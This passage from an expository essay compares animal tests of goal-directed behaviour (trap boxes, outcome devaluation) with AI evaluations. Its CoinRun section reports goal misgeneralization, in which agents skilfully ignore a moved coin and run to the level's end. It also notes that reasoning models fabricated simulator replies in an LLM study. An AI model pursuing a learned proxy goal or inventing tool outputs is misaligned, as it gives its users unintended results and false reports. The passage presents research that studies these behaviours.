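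The same chapter reports that all eight 3½-year-olds tested on a transparent trap box solved it. As a control, the researchers covered the box for another group and put stickers where the traps and barriers were. The stickers were just as reliable a guide, but no child of that age solved the covered version in 40 trials. If the children had solved the transparent box by learning an arbitrary visual cue, the stickers should have worked equally well.

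Povinelli and Henley (2020) remain sceptical of such evidence from animals. They argue that researchers need a task familiar enough for the animal to make sense of it, but new enough to require higher-order reasoning, and that nobody has a principled way to find that balance. Designers of altered-rule tests have the same difficulty in deciding whether a rule is new to a model.

### Changing the worth of the end

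The trap experiments changed how the animals could get the food and assumed that they wanted it. Outcome devaluation makes the outcome less attractive without changing how to get it. Psychologists use it to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains that an animal performs a goal-directed action with the goal in memory. A habit may lead to the same goal, but the animal performs it more automatically. Long practice can turn an action into a habit.

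In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of liquid food. Before each of two tests, they had 45 minutes to eat either that flavour or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating the flavour they had worked for than after eating the other one. General fullness can't explain this, because they ate similar amounts before both tests.

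The lever delivered no food during these tests, so the mice had to rely on what they already knew about the lever and its outcome. If it had delivered food, they could have discovered that the food no longer appealed to them and learned to press less. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats chose between two levers that had earned different foods. During the first five minutes, when neither lever delivered anything, all three groups pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten their fill of.

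A failure to respond to devaluation is harder to interpret. The rats in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* pressed less for devalued food after 16 training sessions but not after 31, which fits a habit forming gradually. But rats with only two or eight sessions, who had hardly had time to form a habit, didn't press less either. They may not yet have learned what the lever produced.

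A tester could run a similar test on the grid by giving the agent an energy meter and filling it before the run. An agent that pursues food for energy should stay where it is, while a planner instructed to reach the cell should go anyway. But if training included many runs with a full meter, staying put could be another stored response. Devaluation is even harder to apply to a language model through its prompt. If the tester writes that the food no longer matters, a model that stops may only be following the new instruction.

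### The coin that moved

The best-known test of a moved goal in AI uses CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still handled the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

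Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's skills carry over to new conditions but the intended goal does not. These agents seemed to have a goal by the criterion of reaching the same end through different means, since they kept reaching the end of newly generated levels. If a test had changed the obstacles but left the coin in its usual place, each run would have counted as success at getting the coin.

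Counting coins can also mislead about whether an agent is pursuing them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done 3.63 percentage points better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, and so ran into a few more coins by accident.

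It is also unclear whether the agents were pursuing the right-hand side or the wall beside which the coin had always stood. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so the agent's predictions suggested a different target from its movements.

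Sometimes training doesn't determine a correct answer. In a maze game, another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. This shows that the agent had come to rely on colour, but it wasn't a mistake, because the rewards had never indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

More varied training greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. These results come from small game-playing networks and don't show how often current language models pursue the wrong goal.

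### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A system can fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance).

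Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average of 14 cm, and the model could average 16 cm if it made full use of its skill at measuring. If it averages 15 cm, it scores (15 − 14)/(16 − 14), or 0.5. Another model measures less accurately and could average at most 15 cm. If it does average 15 cm, it scores 1, although its towers are no taller than the first model's.

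Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. In one part, the model measured a single block as often as it liked. Each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for one reading and 0.2 cm for the average of 16. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations using the observed errors to predict how well the model would build if it measured that carefully throughout.

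The study tested eight models in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 random seeds per task. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and given the margins of error, they may not have fallen short at all. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. The study excluded reasoning models because they often made up the simulator's replies.

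A low score may still reflect a missing ability. Everitt and colleagues report that their measure doesn't simply track the decline in performance as a model's context grows, but combining several skills may itself be an ability, and testing each skill separately wouldn't show that a model lacks it. A high score doesn't establish that the model has a goal of its own. The prompt states the goal in every task, so a planner that follows instructions could score 1, as could a stored routine that performs as well as the model's abilities allow.

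Persistence is also ambiguous evidence that a system pursues a goal. Everitt and colleagues considered using the number of measurements as a sign of goal-directedness, since each measurement helps less than the one before. But they point out that language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so a long series of measurements might be a loop rather than a deliberate effort.

Arghal and colleagues, whose model sometimes picked up a useless key, likewise warn that consistent failure may come from limited capability. Their model's performance held up under changes that left the grid equally difficult but fell as the task became harder. Because behaviour alone is ambiguous, they also tested whether they could read information about the goal from the model's internal activity.

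Suppose the gate is hard enough that the planner and the agent pursuing the food each get past it only 30% of the time, while stored detours still succeed 5% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability that the agent pursues the food from 10% to just 8.5%. If both could get past the gate 90% of the time, as before, a failure would lower that probability to about 2%. The tester therefore has to check that the agent can read the rule and plan a route before treating a failure as evidence that it has no goal.
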